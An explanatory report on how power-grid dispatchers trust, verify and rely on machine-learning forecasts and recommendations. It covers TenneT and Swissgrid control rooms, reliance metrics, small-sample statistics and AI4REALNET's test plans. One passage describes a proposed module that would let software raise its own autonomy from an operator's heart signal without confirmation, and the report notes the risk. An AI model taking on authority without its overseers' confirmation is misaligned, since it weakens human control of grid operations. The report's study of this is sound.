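# How Power Grid Operators Trust, Question and Rely on Machine-Learning Advice

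## What do grid operators decide, and where does machine learning enter?

A power grid operator, also called a dispatcher, monitors the high-voltage network from a control room and orders the actions that keep it within safe limits. Operators work for transmission companies, which run the lines, transformers and substations between large power stations and local networks. Some of the information on their screens now comes from machine learning, meaning programs that engineers fit to data instead of writing every rule by hand. These programs forecast wind and solar output, flag grid states that look unsafe, and propose remedies, but a person still decides what to do with the advice.

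Few outsiders get to watch this work. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT through the end of one shift and the start of the next, and could talk with four of them. For *Understanding Cognitive and Collaborative Work*, researchers spent about 90 hours with 15 operators in the western United States. Both studies were small, but they took place in working control rooms.

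### A shift at the desk

Ferraro (2025), in *Electricity never stops flowing*, describes part of a night shift at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, where she works. Of the three people on duty, one kept an overview of the grid, one balanced generation against consumption, and one handled outages and switching. One of them told her that twenty years ago the company needed redispatch about once a year. Redispatch means ordering power stations to change their output so that a line carries less power. Swissgrid now does it several times a day, mainly because sun and wind make generation fluctuate.

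Operators watch voltages and the flow on every line. They can change which paths are available or how much power enters and leaves the grid, but they cannot send power down a line of their choice. Power divides among the available paths according to their electrical resistance. A line that carries too much power heats up and expands until a protection device disconnects it.

Operators must keep present power flows within limits. They must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires that if any single element is lost, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, the remaining equipment can cope without breaching security limits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes this rule law in the European Union.

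*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an artificial training grid. Three lines run side by side between two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit, so nothing is overloaded. If either of them failed, the other would have to take both loads, which an operator can work out mentally as about 140% of its limit. The software calculates an overload of 34.8% instead of 40%, presumably because some of the power would take another route. The remaining line would still trip, and its load would move to other lines, which might trip in turn. Operators use the term congestion when a line or transformer is carrying more power than it safely can, or would be after a failure.

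Software repeats the calculation for a long list of possible failures. North American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most companies run one every five minutes. A single run for the western grid can cover more than 9,000 failures.

During Koster's visit, the loading of one line at TenneT rose to 110%. If that figure refers to N-1 capacity, which is only about half of what the equipment can physically carry, the line was still well below its physical limit. Operators may tolerate 100 to 120% of N-1 capacity for a while, knowing that certain failures during that time would cause a real overload. The operator waited, checked the network map for nearby equipment that might give relief, and looked up the forecast, which showed no congestion.

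At 120% the alarms went off and he looked for a remedial action, a step that removes or prevents a limit violation. He began with topology switching, which changes how lines and busbars connect so that power takes other paths. (Busbars are the metal bars in a substation where circuits meet.) He thought of two reroutings and tested each in the control system's study mode, but neither was enough. Redispatch would take too long, and forcing a plant to shut down carried high risks. He then considered isolating a section of the grid, which was outside the standard sequence. He confirmed in study mode that this would clear the overload but leave the grid without N-1 security. He accepted that, specified the switching sequence and passed it to a regional colleague to carry out.

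With the stopgap in place, he arranged redispatch to remove a 50 MW surplus. The first producer's reduction was too small, so he filed a second request with another producer. While he waited, he found the cause, a plant that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

Operators can only choose actions that will take effect in time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose a line is forecast to overload at 15:00. A switching action that takes five minutes can wait until 14:55, but a power station that needs two hours to start must get the order by 13:00. Operators therefore have to decide on slow actions using forecasts, before they know whether the overload will happen.

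New software enters a workplace where people already routinely confirm what others tell them. Many orders still go by telephone. Anderson and colleagues write that operators in US control rooms coordinate most actions with field crews and other centres through three-way spoken communication, in which one person gives the order, the other repeats it, and the first confirms. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, analysed transcripts and interviews from a blackout and found that operators often rang each other for information they could have got from their own displays, because they wanted corroboration. At Swissgrid, a switching operator told Ferraro that crews on the pylons trust the control room to check that a line is dead, and that the control room has to trust the crews to follow the safety measures.

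Operators confirm so much because skipping an ordinary check can lead to a widespread blackout, as it did in Europe in 2006, with no machine learning involved. On 4 November the German company E.ON Netz switched off a double 380 kV line so that a ship could pass. It had planned the switching with its neighbours for the early hours of the next day. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006), from the association of European transmission companies at the time, found that E.ON Netz told its neighbours of the new time very late and did not check that the system would be secure. Its staff also paid no specific attention to the different protection settings at the two ends of another, heavily loaded line. Lines tripped in a cascade, the European grid split into three areas, and more than 15 million households lost supply, as the trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported from the final inquiry.

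### Why procedures, simulation and experience count

Operators answer for their decisions, and they have three established ways to justify them: procedures, simulation and experience. Procedures contain work that engineers did in advance. The most severe violations leave 15 to 30 minutes for a response, too little time for a new study, so engineers study them beforehand and write down the steps. Operators use simulation to estimate the size of an effect. An experienced operator knows that switching in a capacitor raises the local voltage, but Anderson and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual state.

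Operators mostly rely on experience to decide which action to simulate. For this point, Anderson and colleagues use a model that the psychologist Gary Klein developed by studying firefighters. In his model, an expert recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one plausible action, imagines how it would play out, and moves to another only if the first one fails. Grid operators also test the action with a computer study, and Koster's case looks much like this.

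Researchers differ on how much operators rely on procedure. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French transmission company RTE stress in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators adapt their decisions and do more than replay prepared scenarios. Koster was struck by how closely the TenneT operator followed a protocol, from monitoring to switching to redispatch. The incident supports both views, because the operator followed the usual sequence of steps until he had exhausted it, then improvised, and even then ran a study before giving the order.

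Operators' backgrounds matter too. Many TenneT operators started out in substations, and the company trains them itself because no outside course teaches the job. American operators often come from line crews or from running naval reactors. Anderson and colleagues describe operators as sceptical of new technology and insistent on consistency and accuracy, unlike engineers, who like novelty. They base this generalisation on a review of practice and earlier literature, not a survey, and it would be a mistake to use it to explain every rejected recommendation.

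The established methods that machine-learning tools compete with also have faults. The standard failure calculation compares one steady state with another and assumes that the grid reaches the second without losing stability. It also gives a wrong result if a switch position in the grid model is wrong.

### What a tool hands the operator

Control rooms automated many tasks before machine learning arrived. In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) list adjusting generation, forecasting demand and renewables, and security assessment among the tasks that software already does. Security assessment means judging whether the grid would stay stable and within limits after each of a list of possible failures. Switching, studying planned outages and dealing with emergencies remained manual in most control rooms.

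Sorting the newer tools by output is useful because the output determines what an operator can check. A forecast gives a number for a later hour, such as the wind power at noon or the expected flow on a line. An operator can compare it with the weather and market prices but can't confirm it until that hour. Operators at TenneT received forecasts every one to three hours with no explanation for the predicted congestion, so they had to work out the causes themselves.

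Other tools classify the grid as secure or insecure. Simulating the moments after a fault can require a high-performance computer, and a trained model can estimate the result far faster. However, checking that estimate means running the simulation the model was meant to avoid. Researchers have proposed artificial intelligence for this kind of analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that few if any such tools had reached control rooms, because the layout of the grid keeps changing, which makes valid training data hard to produce.

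An alarm directs attention to a problem, and its absence suggests that there is none. A missed alarm is therefore hard to catch, because nothing appears on the screen for the operator to question. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed assistant that would alert operators in advance when confidence in its actions is low.

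A ranked set of actions comes closest to what operators produce themselves. GridOptions, a tool TenneT has put into its control room to help with congestion, offers several plans with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Operators can test a proposed plan with the same study they use for their own ideas. The study shows whether the plan relieves the congested line, but not whether the list is missing a better one.

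Last, a language model can answer typed questions in sentences, for example about a procedure or last night's outages. To check an answer, the operator must first find out what it is based on.

### Three ways to divide the work

The same output can leave more or less of the decision with the operator. AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, distinguishes three modes, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues define:

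- **Assistance.** Software collects and combines information and may suggest options. The operator alone carries out the action. The project's own term is "AI-assisted full human control".
- **Teaming.** Operator and software can each observe, decide and act, and information flows both ways so that each side's actions are visible to the other. The operator might alter a proposed switching plan, for instance, and the software would learn from the change.
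- **Autonomous operation under supervision.** Software performs defined functions by itself, such as keeping the lines of one region below their limits. The operator directs these functions and steps in when a fault occurs.

Nearly all deployed tools are in the assistance mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who in 2025 called AI decision support in control rooms "still in its infancy", say that GridOptions offers only assistance. In the incident that Koster recorded, the systems displayed values and ran the calculations the operator requested, but none suggested an alternative or flagged that the forecast and the measurements disagreed. Researchers therefore know mostly about how grid operators treat machine advice that they are free to ignore.

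### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that a tool will help under uncertainty, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. They often occur together, but an operator with two minutes left may follow a tool she doubts because she has nothing better. Another may think highly of a tool and still run a study every time because he bears the responsibility. Researchers do not always separate the two concepts. Mussi and colleagues, for example, define overtrust as human reliance that exceeds the system's reliability, which defines the attitude by the behaviour.

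Whether the advice was right matters when judging an operator's reliance on it. Suppose a tool proposes opening a coupler, the switch that joins two busbars, to relieve a line that would overload if its neighbour failed.

| | The operator accepts | The operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | A study confirms the plan, the operator orders the switching, and the line now has room for its neighbour's load. | Under-reliance: the operator dislikes the unfamiliar layout and pays two power stations to change their output instead. |
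| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the tool's grid model includes a line that a repair crew has taken out. The operator orders the switching and another line overloads. | The operator knows about the crew, sees that the plan needs the missing line, and drops it. |

Over-reliance also includes missing a problem because a tool didn't flag it. Psychologists call this an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, which is acting on a wrong suggestion. The TenneT operator avoided an error of omission when he believed the rising measurement over a forecast that showed no congestion.

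Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. They can also happen without it. If the tool and the operator's simulation use the same faulty grid model, even a careful check will confirm bad advice.

General suspicion is a poor way to avoid a tool's errors. Suppose a tool is right 95 times in 100. An operator who accepts everything makes five errors. One who rejects 20 recommendations at random will on average catch one bad one and throw away 19 good ones. These mistakes are not equally serious, since rejecting a good plan usually wastes money or time, while accepting a bad one may put supply at risk. Even so, the operator gains most from knowing when the tool is likely to fail. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand. If a tool does well on ordinary days but badly when several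 lines are out for maintenance, an operator who trusts it equally on both kinds of day has poorly calibrated trust, even if that trust matches the tool's average reliability.

Operators have to learn this from cases that are often unclear. Koster notes that congestion rarely has one right answer, since a plan may be safer than another but more expensive. An operator who acts on a warning and then sees no overload also cannot easily tell whether the action prevented one or the warning was false.

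## How are operators' trust, reliance and workload measured?

Researchers who study operators also need to know which advice was right, and they have similar difficulty finding out. They can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to measure reliance by recording what the operator does.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) combined questionnaires, a heart sensor, action logs and interviews at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They tested ACAT, an experimental neural network that recommends actions when the loss of one element would push the grid outside its limits. One participant worked through seven scenarios on an artificial grid in a replica control room, once with ACAT's advice and once without. With only one participant, the trial can show how to take the measurements but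 provides little evidence about operators in general.

### Questionnaires

After each scenario the participant filled in a trust questionnaire adapted from one that Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published in 2000. They split trust into five constructs:

- reliability, meaning that the system performs consistently
- technical competence, meaning that it performs accurately
- understandability, meaning that a user can grasp how it works and predict what it will do
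- faith, the belief that it will do well in future, even in situations where nobody has tested it
- personal attachment, a strong preference for working with it

Respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Wenskovitch and colleagues reworded "The system analyzes problems consistently" to name ACAT, and wrote a version about the operator's own procedures for the trials without the tool. This gave them a baseline for interpreting the tool's ratings. A rating of 3.5 for a new tool would be about the same as a 3.4 for existing procedures, but well below a 4.8.

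The ratings record operators' perceptions, so an operator can give a tool top marks for reliability even if it is often wrong. A high total score or a high rating for faith can therefore indicate too much trust. Developers had trained ACAT on a single grid model with a fixed layout, so great faith in it on a different layout would have been misplaced. To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers need the tool's error rate in the situations the operator is rating.

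*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how people check AI answers against an article, used a shorter scale with three statements: that the respondent could trust the tool, was confident in it, and found it reliable. Operators could answer these between two tasks, but a drop in the score would not show whether the tool seemed inaccurate or merely hard to understand.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings, which can hide a change. If a tool reduces time pressure and raises frustration by the same amount, the average stays the same.

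Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the scales differ. The index normally runs from 0 to 100, but Wenskovitch and colleagues used a six-point scale and *To Believe or Not To Believe* uses a scale from 0 to 20. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10, with a warning that the results are not directly comparable with published values. Wenskovitch and colleagues support the index by citing correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 with other workload questionnaires. Those correlations show that people answer similar questionnaires in similar ways, but they don't show that the answers reflect people's actual mental workload.

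The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, consists of ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, that operators rate from 1 to 5. Researchers subtract 1 from the rating of each favourable statement and subtract the rating of each unfavourable one from 5. They then add the ten results and multiply by 2.5 to get a score between 0 and 100. An operator who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the tool 75. Scores aren't percentages, and the average across many products is about 68. The scale is good for comparing two versions of a screen, but a tool that gives bad advice can still score well if it is pleasant to use.

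### Heartbeats and eye movements

Operators answer questionnaires after the work or interrupt it to do so, while a chest sensor records their heartbeat throughout. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall when mental workload rises. Heart rate is a less reliable measure, since some studies found that it rises under load and others that it falls.

Suppose four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. Their standard deviation, called SDNN, is about 29 milliseconds. Another measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared change from one interval to the next. The changes here are 50, −60 and 50 milliseconds, so RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. Real recordings need far more beats. Wenskovitch and colleagues also compared slow fluctuations in the heart signal (0.04 to 0.15 cycles per second) with faster ones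 (0.15 to 0.4). They took a low SDNN together with a high ratio of slow to fast fluctuations as evidence of high workload. The measures gave mixed results in one scenario, and in another the participant solved the problem from memory, too quickly for the sensor to collect enough data.

Even a clear drop in variability doesn't show why an operator is working harder. The operator may be struggling with a confusing recommendation or carefully checking a plausible one. Low workload is just as ambiguous, because accepting advice without reading it takes little effort.

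Asking operators to explain their thinking as they work would help, but talking can add to their workload. Wenskovitch and colleagues therefore noted only spontaneous remarks and held a short interview after each trial. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, however, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) were studying how operators reason, so they asked senior and regional operators to think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room.

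An eye tracker records where someone looks, for how long and in what order. It could show whether an operator looked at the simulation result before accepting a plan, or stopped scanning the line loadings once a tool was running. This makes it useful for studying automation bias, which people may not notice in themselves. But an operator can look at a number without taking it in. Eye tracking is also difficult in control rooms, because operators turn between several screens and a video wall, which in the Pacific Northwest replica has 40 monitors. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also react to screen brightness. Wenskovitch and colleagues logged button presses and hovers, which are easier to collect but don't show what an operator reads without clicking or hovering.

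### Time and penalty scores

Since congestion rarely has one right answer, researchers can't simply mark an operator's plan right or wrong. Wenskovitch and colleagues scored the participant's work with three numbers:

| Measure | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Completion time | Time from the appearance of the problem until the participant put a plan into effect |
| Action penalty | Number of separate actions, such as starting a generator, combined with the total change in generation |
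| System penalty | Sum of the amounts by which components are still outside their limits |

A short completion time may mean that the tool helped, that the operator accepted its plan without checking, or that she remembered the problem. She saw each scenario twice, though never on the same day.

The penalties need similarly careful interpretation. One line loaded 12 percentage points above its limit adds as much to a simple sum as three lines that are each 4 points above theirs, although an operator might worry much more about the single line. A low action penalty can come from an efficient plan or from stopping too early, so researchers have to read it alongside the system penalty. An operator who redispatches a little extra in case the forecast is wrong gets a higher action penalty.

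### Counting errors in both directions

None of these measures shows whether the operator accepted the right recommendations. For that, researchers need two rates:

**Over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations**

**Under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations**

Take 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and three imaginary operators.

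| | Accepts everything | Checks the advice | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 89% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The operator who accepts every recommendation scores perfectly on acceptance and makes one more correct decision than the operator who checks, but she catches none of the ten errors. The operator who checks catches eight errors and wrongly rejects nine good recommendations. Her decisions do less harm overall if accepting a bad plan is more than 9/8, or about 1.13, times as harmful as rejecting a good one, and on a power grid it will often be far more harmful than that.

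The two rates leave some behaviour out. An operator may change one switch in a proposed plan, and researchers must decide beforehand whether that counts as accepting it. She may also agree with a plan she would have chosen anyway, which isn't reliance. Researchers can tell agreement from reliance by asking for her own plan before they show her the tool's, but this makes the task less realistic. They must measure missed alarms separately, as the share of the problems the tool missed that the operator missed too.

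The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, so it can't be calculated if every recommendation in a test is right. Operators who check every recommendation and operators who check none may both accept them all, and their results will look the same. Waiting for the tool to make mistakes naturally doesn't solve this. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, a test of 12 recommendations has a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) of containing no errors. If the test contains only one error, each operator's rate can only be 0% or 100%.

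Researchers therefore introduce errors deliberately. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), from outside the grid field, describes a preliminary study in which one group of university students got deliberately wrong answers. The proposed follow-up would also ask participants to rate their trust at set checkpoints, to find where their stated trust differs from how much they delegate.

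Deliberately giving wrong advice is harder in studies of grid operators. Researchers cannot do it while operators are running a real grid, so they must use a simulator, where mistakes cause no blackouts. The test also takes a long time if errors are as rare as they would be in practice. Presenting 20 wrong recommendations at a realistic rate of one in ten requires 200 scenarios, which at 15 minutes each take 50 hours per operator. Researchers can shorten the test by making half the recommendations wrong, but operators will soon notice and stop trusting the tool, which changes the behaviour under study.

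These obstacles help explain why claims about reliance often lack numbers. Koster and colleagues write that GridOptions, TenneT's congestion tool, reduces both over- and under-reliance because it presents evidence for and against several options. That is a reasonable argument for the design, but to confirm it, someone would have to count how many bad options operators choose with and without that evidence.

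### What a sample of eight can show

Suppose researchers plant one wrong recommendation, show it to eight operators, and all eight reject it. The measured over-reliance is 0%. To see how high the true rate could be, call it *p*. The chance that all eight reject the advice is (1 − *p*) to the power of 8. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at its upper end, so the upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 0.025:

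*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.37

The interval runs from 0% to 37%, so a recommendation that would mislead more than a third of operators could still produce eight perfect results.

More decisions from the same eight people add less information than independent decisions would, because some operators are habitually more cautious than others. If each operator judges ten recommendations, and decisions by the same person correlate at 0.3, the 80 decisions carry about as much information as 22 independent ones (80 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)).

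Researchers in other fields can recruit many more people. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on course scheduling, had 157 participants, one fewer than the number calculated to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Few control rooms employ that many operators. North American operators need a certificate, and someone equally qualified has to cover for anyone who takes part in a test during a shift. Students are easier to find, but they haven't learned which lines on a particular grid tend to overload, and that knowledge may be what lets an operator spot bad advice.

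The confidence interval also assumes that the eight operators are a random sample, which they rarely are. Colleagues at one transmission company share a grid, a training course and a set of procedures, so a study there can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of working at that company. Using volunteers adds another bias if they are more curious about new software than other operators. A larger group from the same control room would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove either problem.

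### AI4REALNET's test programme

AI4REALNET, the European project whose three modes of human-AI work appear above, plans to measure many of these things together. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of just under €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by its coordinator, Bessa. It has an open-source simulator for each of its three fields (power grids, railways and air traffic). TenneT and the French company RTE are partners.

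Test participants are to use an interface called InteractiveAI. It came out of an earlier collaboration between the French research institute IRT SystemX, RTE, the railway company SNCF, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation and the telecoms company Orange, according to the institute's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025). Bessa says it shows a live view of the network, a history of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions the operator can adopt. Because all three fields use the same interface, researchers can present advice to a grid operator and a train dispatcher in much the same way.

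The project's evaluation protocol contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report for the year to September 2025 on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. Some indicators concern the software, such as how well it recovers from simulated failures and cyberattacks. Others concern people, and the protocol includes procedures for assessing workload, trust and user experience. If researchers tested all 62 indicators for differences at the usual 5% threshold, and no real differences existed, about three would still appear significant by chance.

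AI4REALNET has also produced a module that estimates an operator's cognitive performance and stress from an electrocardiogram, using a model fitted to that person. Beyond evaluation, the module is intended to let software adjust its own level of autonomy to the operator's state without the operator's confirmation. An ambiguous heart signal would then have more serious consequences than in a study. For example, if the software misclassified careful checking as overload, it would take tasks away from an operator who was doing them well.

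AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns meant to produce all the project's results. As of May 2026, CORDIS's list of the project's public reports and papers includes the protocol and a user-experience evaluation of a congestion tool, but no results from either campaign. A wider search found none either, so this report can't give participant numbers or reliance rates. In February 2026, Bessa still described the integration of the software components at RTE as planned for April.

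In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) tested a method for resolving conflicts between trains in five simulated scenarios. Their baseline ended in deadlock every time, while the new method got all the trains through. They state that the work includes no user studies, so it doesn't show whether a dispatcher would accept the method's proposals or notice a bad one. The paper could be mistaken for a campaign result because its title refers to a "pilot validation" and five of its seven authors also worked on the paper by Mussi and colleagues.

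## What explanations do operators ask for?

Operators can check a recommendation only against what the tool shows them and what they can find elsewhere. Most published ideas about what the tool should show come from designers. Evidence from operators comes mainly from Koster's visit to TenneT and from workshops with French grid staff, and neither was a survey in which operators compared explanations.

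Operators sometimes ask for information outright. More often, an observer sees them searching for it and infers that they need it. Designers also assume needs that no operator has mentioned to them.

### What operators said and what they did

Koster spoke with two senior operators, who mostly dealt with congestion, and two regular operators, who handled daily tasks and maintenance. Their clearest request was for better data rather than explanations, and they stressed that forecasts had to be more frequent and of higher quality.

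Koster identified the need for explanations by watching operators work. When a forecast showed congestion, they looked for the cause in weather reports, maintenance schedules and market prices. The cause affects whether they need to act. If producers are likely to cut their output soon because prices are falling, the operator can wait for the congestion to clear. If a line is out for maintenance all day, waiting probably won't help.

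Operators also compared the software's output with other systems before deciding. Koster connects this habit to their responsibility for the outcome, which makes them want to verify both the tool's output and their own choice. The comparison took a lot of time and mental effort when forecasts and live measurements disagreed.

Advice is harder to check when one program uses another's output. At TenneT, the control system supplies measurements, forecasting software predicts the load on each line, and GridOptions uses those predictions to propose strategies. Koster found that this processing speeds up planning but distances operators from the details they often need for checking. An operator who doubts a proposed strategy may have to go back through two other systems to find the wrong number.

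Operators also explain the state of the grid to each other, for example when they hand over a shift. *Creating StoryLines* (Sahel, Mackay and Marot, 2023) describes two years of work with French grid operators to design a tool for these handovers. Researchers can learn from handovers what operators think a colleague needs to know, without asking operators to imagine a future tool.

### Seven questions about a recommendation

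The observations and the designers' proposals together cover seven questions an operator might have about a tool's advice. The evidence that operators want answers is much stronger for some of these questions than for others.

| Question | Evidence from operators | What designers propose |
|---|---|---|
| What is causing the problem? | TenneT operators searched several systems for causes. | Show the cause and related events with each problem. |
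| What will the grid look like after the action? | A TenneT operator ran a study of each switching idea before acting. | Show the expected effect of each action. |
| What were the alternatives, and why did they lose? | TenneT operators compared GridOptions' strategies with their own judgement. French workshops approved a function for comparing recommendations. | Give evidence for and against each option. |
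| How uncertain is the forecast? | Decisions at TenneT depended strongly on how predictable the situation was. | Show the uncertainty and its probable cause. |
| Are the input data valid? | TenneT operators compared forecasts with live measurements. | Let software make the comparison continuously. |
| Is the tool outside its competence? | None from these studies. | Warn the operator when the software's confidence is low. |
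| Does the advice fit existing procedure? | A TenneT operator worked through a protocol-like sequence. After the French workshops, designers separated procedures from other solutions. | Recommend a procedure where one exists. |

Operators may need warnings about the limits of a tool's competence even though they haven't asked for them. On an unfamiliar grid layout, recommendations from a tool such as ACAT might look as convincing as usual, so an operator would have no particular reason to ask whether the tool was still reliable.

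Studies from other fields give some support for such warnings. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) examined 236 articles and reviewed 48 in detail, focusing mainly on air traffic control. They found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance. But greater trust is not always desirable, and a warning is useful mainly if it lowers trust when the tool is likely to be wrong.

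Theis and colleagues also found that developers want to know how a model works internally, while end users want to know about its results and behaviour. Koster's observations at TenneT fit this, since the operators asked mostly about the grid. AI4REALNET has reviewed methods of both kinds for its own tools. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by their influence, which mainly tells people about the model. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the model to give different advice, and an operator could watch for that change.

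Some proposals go well beyond what operators are known to have requested. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest "mirroring", in which software shows operators patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their biases. This might be useful, but the idea comes from theory about how people learn.

### How needs change as a problem gets closer

Koster and colleagues used two think-aloud sessions at TenneT to study how operators' reasoning depends on the time available. They don't report how many operators took part, but the sessions appear to have been part of the visit during which Koster observed eight.

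The sessions showed that operators' decisions depend strongly on the time left and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day before a problem, operators have plenty of time but an unreliable forecast, whereas once it arises they know what it is but have little time to deal with it. Koster and colleagues concluded that a tool should work differently in three timeframes, and wrote a scenario for each.

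In real time, the operator needs one workable plan quickly. The scenario begins with an equipment failure that leaves the grid outside its security limits. The operator looks at plans the software has already prepared and decides to test them against a further failure using the latest data. She limits the calculation to one region and under five minutes, then chooses a plan from the results. She mainly needs to know whether the plan will restore a safe state. Koster's observations support keeping the display this simple. During congestion, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loadings, and he judged that information about longer-term issues would have distracted them.

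In the intraday scenario, the software predicts congestion some hours ahead and offers several plans, so the operator has time to compare trade-offs. She notices that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective plans, so she keeps it and asks for the best addition at a second substation. She then repeats the process to deal with the congestion that remains. This produces a set of staggered plans, which add actions only if the situation requires them. To choose among them, she needs to see how much congestion each addition removes and how much cost, risk and complexity it adds. The software then retests the plans on each new forecast and alerts her when they no longer suffice.

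An operator planning a day ahead has to compare several forecasts. The software shows her four, which all predict congestion but differ on where it will occur and how severe it will be, because the weather is uncertain. She asks for plans for two of the forecasts and has the software test each plan against the other forecast. Even when she finds a combination that covers both, she waits, because the forecasts will probably change. At this stage she needs to know what the forecasts have in common and what makes them differ, and it is too early to explain why one plan is best.

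Operators have not tried these scenarios, which describe how a future tool might work. The think-aloud sessions support the general point that operators' needs change with time and uncertainty, but the details for each timeframe come from the researchers. They chose the three periods to match TenneT's organisation and developed the scenarios with control-room experts and engineers. Koster's observations covered a single working day, so they are better evidence of how operators handle immediate congestion than of how they plan for the next day.

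Koster wanted operators to evaluate the screen design, but staff shortages made this impractical, so two TenneT experts reviewed it in separate one-hour sessions. One of them, the lead engineer of the optimisation tool, questioned whether operators should steer the calculations so closely. He thought a good optimiser should ideally do the job by itself once someone had set the constraints. If he is right, operators will have less use for explanations of intermediate steps, but they will still need to judge the final plan.

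### Hypervision: tasks instead of alarms

The French transmission company RTE has proposed a broader change in how control rooms present information. In ordinary supervision, many separate applications display data and raise alarms, and operators must work out which alarms belong together and which matter most. Marot and colleagues consider this manageable with up to about ten applications. Their alternative, hypervision, combines the information in a single interface organised around tasks.

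A task would describe a problem, such as an overloaded line, its priority, and the time left to solve it. It would include the likely cause, related events, the people involved, and the available actions with their expected effects. The system would then store the operator's decision with the task.

Marot and colleagues give an example of why it might help to sort tasks by the time left to decide. At 7:00 an operator sees forecasts of two possible incidents. One could happen in area 1 at about 9:00, and three actions could correct it. The other could happen in area 2 at about 8:30, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to order the one preventive action available. Sorting by the time left to decide would put area 2 first, whereas sorting by severity might put area 1 first.

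The operator still has to decide whether to act in area 2. The forecast may not be reliable yet, the action may make area 1 less secure, and the simulation may not include a new maintenance outage. A useful task description would therefore cover how uncertain the forecast is, how the action would affect the rest of the grid, and whether the data are valid.

Marot and colleagues recommend that an assistant show the probable cause of any uncertainty, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast, to help the operator decide what to do next. She may be able to get missing data by telephoning a substation, but if the forecast is poor she may have to wait for the next update. Marot and colleagues also want the assistant to report how the grid responded to an action. They write that control rooms monitor these consequences poorly, so operators miss feedback they could learn from.

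Operators who use hypervision may come to depend on the software's choice of what to show. If the software leaves a problem off the task list, an operator who no longer scans the separate displays may miss it. Marot and colleagues would let operators create tasks and change their order, partly to correct bias in the automatic ranking. Operators could then move a badly ranked task, but they could add a missing one only if they learned about the problem some other way. The paper proposes this design but does not test it with operators.

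### The CAB workshops

The French CAB (Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant) project, which produced the InteractiveAI interface that AI4REALNET now uses, showed its designs to the people who would use them. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes several rounds of workshops for each of four fields: power grids, railways, aircraft and telecoms.

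In the first round, the companies studied existing work through observation, interviews and documents. Operators or experts then discussed which functions an assistant should have. The team used this to write 12 general scenarios and developed one, managing an event, in detail. In RTE's version, the event was a possible overload on a power line, and the assistant recommended solutions. Operators reviewed the scenario in a second round, approving some ideas and correcting others. In later rounds, they worked on rough screen layouts and then interactive mock-ups.

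Needs common to all four fields included contextual information and a way to share tasks with the assistant. After the operators' review, the team divided context into time and place, and recommendations into procedures and solutions. The second division matters for grid operators because they need to check whether an approved procedure applies to the present situation, but for a newly calculated switching plan they also need to check whether it will work.

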